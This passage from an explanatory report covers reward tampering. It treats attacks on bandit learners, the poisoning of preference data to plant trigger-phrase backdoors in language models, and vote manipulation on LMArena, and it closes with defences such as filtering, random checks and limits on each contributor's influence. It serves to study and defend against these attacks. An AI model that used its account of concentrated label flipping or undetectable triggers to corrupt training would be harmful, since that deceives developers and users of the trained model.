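More exploration forces the attacker to alter rewards by a larger total, but it also reduces what the learner earns when there is no attacker. In the ε-greedy simulation, the actions' true average rewards differed by 0.1. A learner that always picked at random one time in ten would try the non-target action about 500 times in 10,000 rounds, and the attacker would have to lower that action's rewards by at least 50 points in total. With no attacker, the same learner would lose about 50 points by trying the inferior action 500 times.

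Randomised algorithms are vulnerable too. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can make any algorithm whose regret per round falls to zero, including EXP3, pick the attacker's target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The amount by which the attacker alters the rewards, averaged over all rounds, also falls to zero.

These attacks are consistent with the guarantees for robust algorithms because the two kinds of study measure the opponent's changes differently. An opponent who had to act before the learner's choice would have to lower the better action's reward in every round. With a gap of 0.1 between the two actions, those reductions would total at least 1,000 points over 10,000 rounds, whereas an opponent who acts after the choice needs to make only a few changes. It therefore matters whether anyone can see an action and alter its reward before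 the learner receives it. Jun and colleagues note that large recommendation systems often collect rewards in one place and update the policy in another, which creates opportunities for such changes.

### Poisoned preference data

The people who supply preference data for a language model can also tamper with its reward. They usually cannot access the training system, but they can submit misleading comparisons, which is called poisoning. One possible aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular word or phrase.

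An opponent can corrupt a model by altering a small share of its training data. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on finding faults in reward models, cites an experiment in which Pathmanathan and colleagues planted harmful backdoors in models trained with DPO by poisoning 0.5% of the data. It also cites a study in which flipping 0.3% of preference labels was enough to manipulate models and get past conventional defences.

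An opponent can concentrate false labels on one kind of prompt, where they may outnumber the correct ones. The Qwen model that Lv and colleagues trained tolerated flipped verdicts on 40% of questions, but those errors were spread at random. Suppose 60 of 10,000 comparisons contain a rare phrase, and an opponent has reversed the labels on 50 of them. Then 99.5% of all the labels are right, but 83% of the labels on comparisons with the phrase are wrong. A reward model that fitted those comparisons separately would score the worse answer 1.6 points higher.

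A single error rate for the whole dataset is therefore a poor measure of this danger, and so is a corruption budget. Fifty false rewards would hardly affect a learner with two actions, 10,000 rounds and a robust algorithm. They could matter more for a language model, which faces a huge variety of prompts and has little evidence about most of them.

*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an attack called RankPoison that made a model write unusually long answers when a prompt began with a trigger word. The attack didn't noticeably harm the model's behaviour on other prompts, so ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal it. The paper also describes results from PoisonBench, a set of tests covering many models, which showed a log-linear relation between the share of poisoned data and its effect. If this means that each tenfold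 increase in the share adds the same amount to the effect, then going from 0.1% to 1% adds as much as going from 1% to 10%, and removing most of the poisoned data would remove a much smaller proportion of the effect.

### Manipulated votes

An opponent can also distort ratings without giving any false ones. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studied LMArena, a website that ranks language models by asking visitors to vote between two answers. The researchers found the language in which a chosen model ranked highest relative to its rivals, then added up to 10,000 copies of real votes in that language, or about 10% of the dataset.

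Suppose a model wins half of its 100,000 comparisons overall but 70% of those in one language. Another 10,000 honest votes in that language would raise its overall share to 51.8%. A filter for dishonest votes would not detect this distortion, because it comes from the choice of questions. *Leaderboard Hacking* adds that the same prompts could bias later tests that reuse them.

The experiment measured rankings, so it doesn't show how many manipulated ratings would change a trained model. But the same mechanism could affect training. If a reward used thumbs-up ratings, as the reward in the GPT-4o update did, a group of users could shift it by rating only certain topics, even if their ratings were sincere.

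### Defences

The most common defence is to filter the data. *SAFER* describes several methods that use simple rules or disagreement among models to find suspect comparisons. These methods work best when honest comparisons contradict the poisoned ones. If almost every comparison containing a rare phrase is poisoned, the poisoned labels agree with one another and may look like a real preference. *SAFER* instead breaks down a reward model's internal activity into interpretable features and uses them to identify the comparisons that most affect a particular behaviour, such as refusing unsafe requests.

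Random checks can detect poisoned comparisons but need a fairly large sample. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a developer must check about 600 comparisons if 0.5% are poisoned, or about 1,000 if 0.3% are. The reviewer must also recognise the poisoned comparison as more than an ordinary mistake. Checking a few comparisons from each contributor is more efficient if the poison comes from a few people. Five checks would have a 97% chance of catching a contributor who reversed half of their labels.

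A developer can also limit each person's influence, much as the layered bandit algorithm limits how much corruption reaches each layer. For example, the developer could train ten reward models, give each contributor's comparisons to only one of them and use the median score. A single dishonest contributor could then corrupt at most one model. Someone with many accounts could still corrupt most of them, so the developer also needs a way to stop one person from using multiple accounts.
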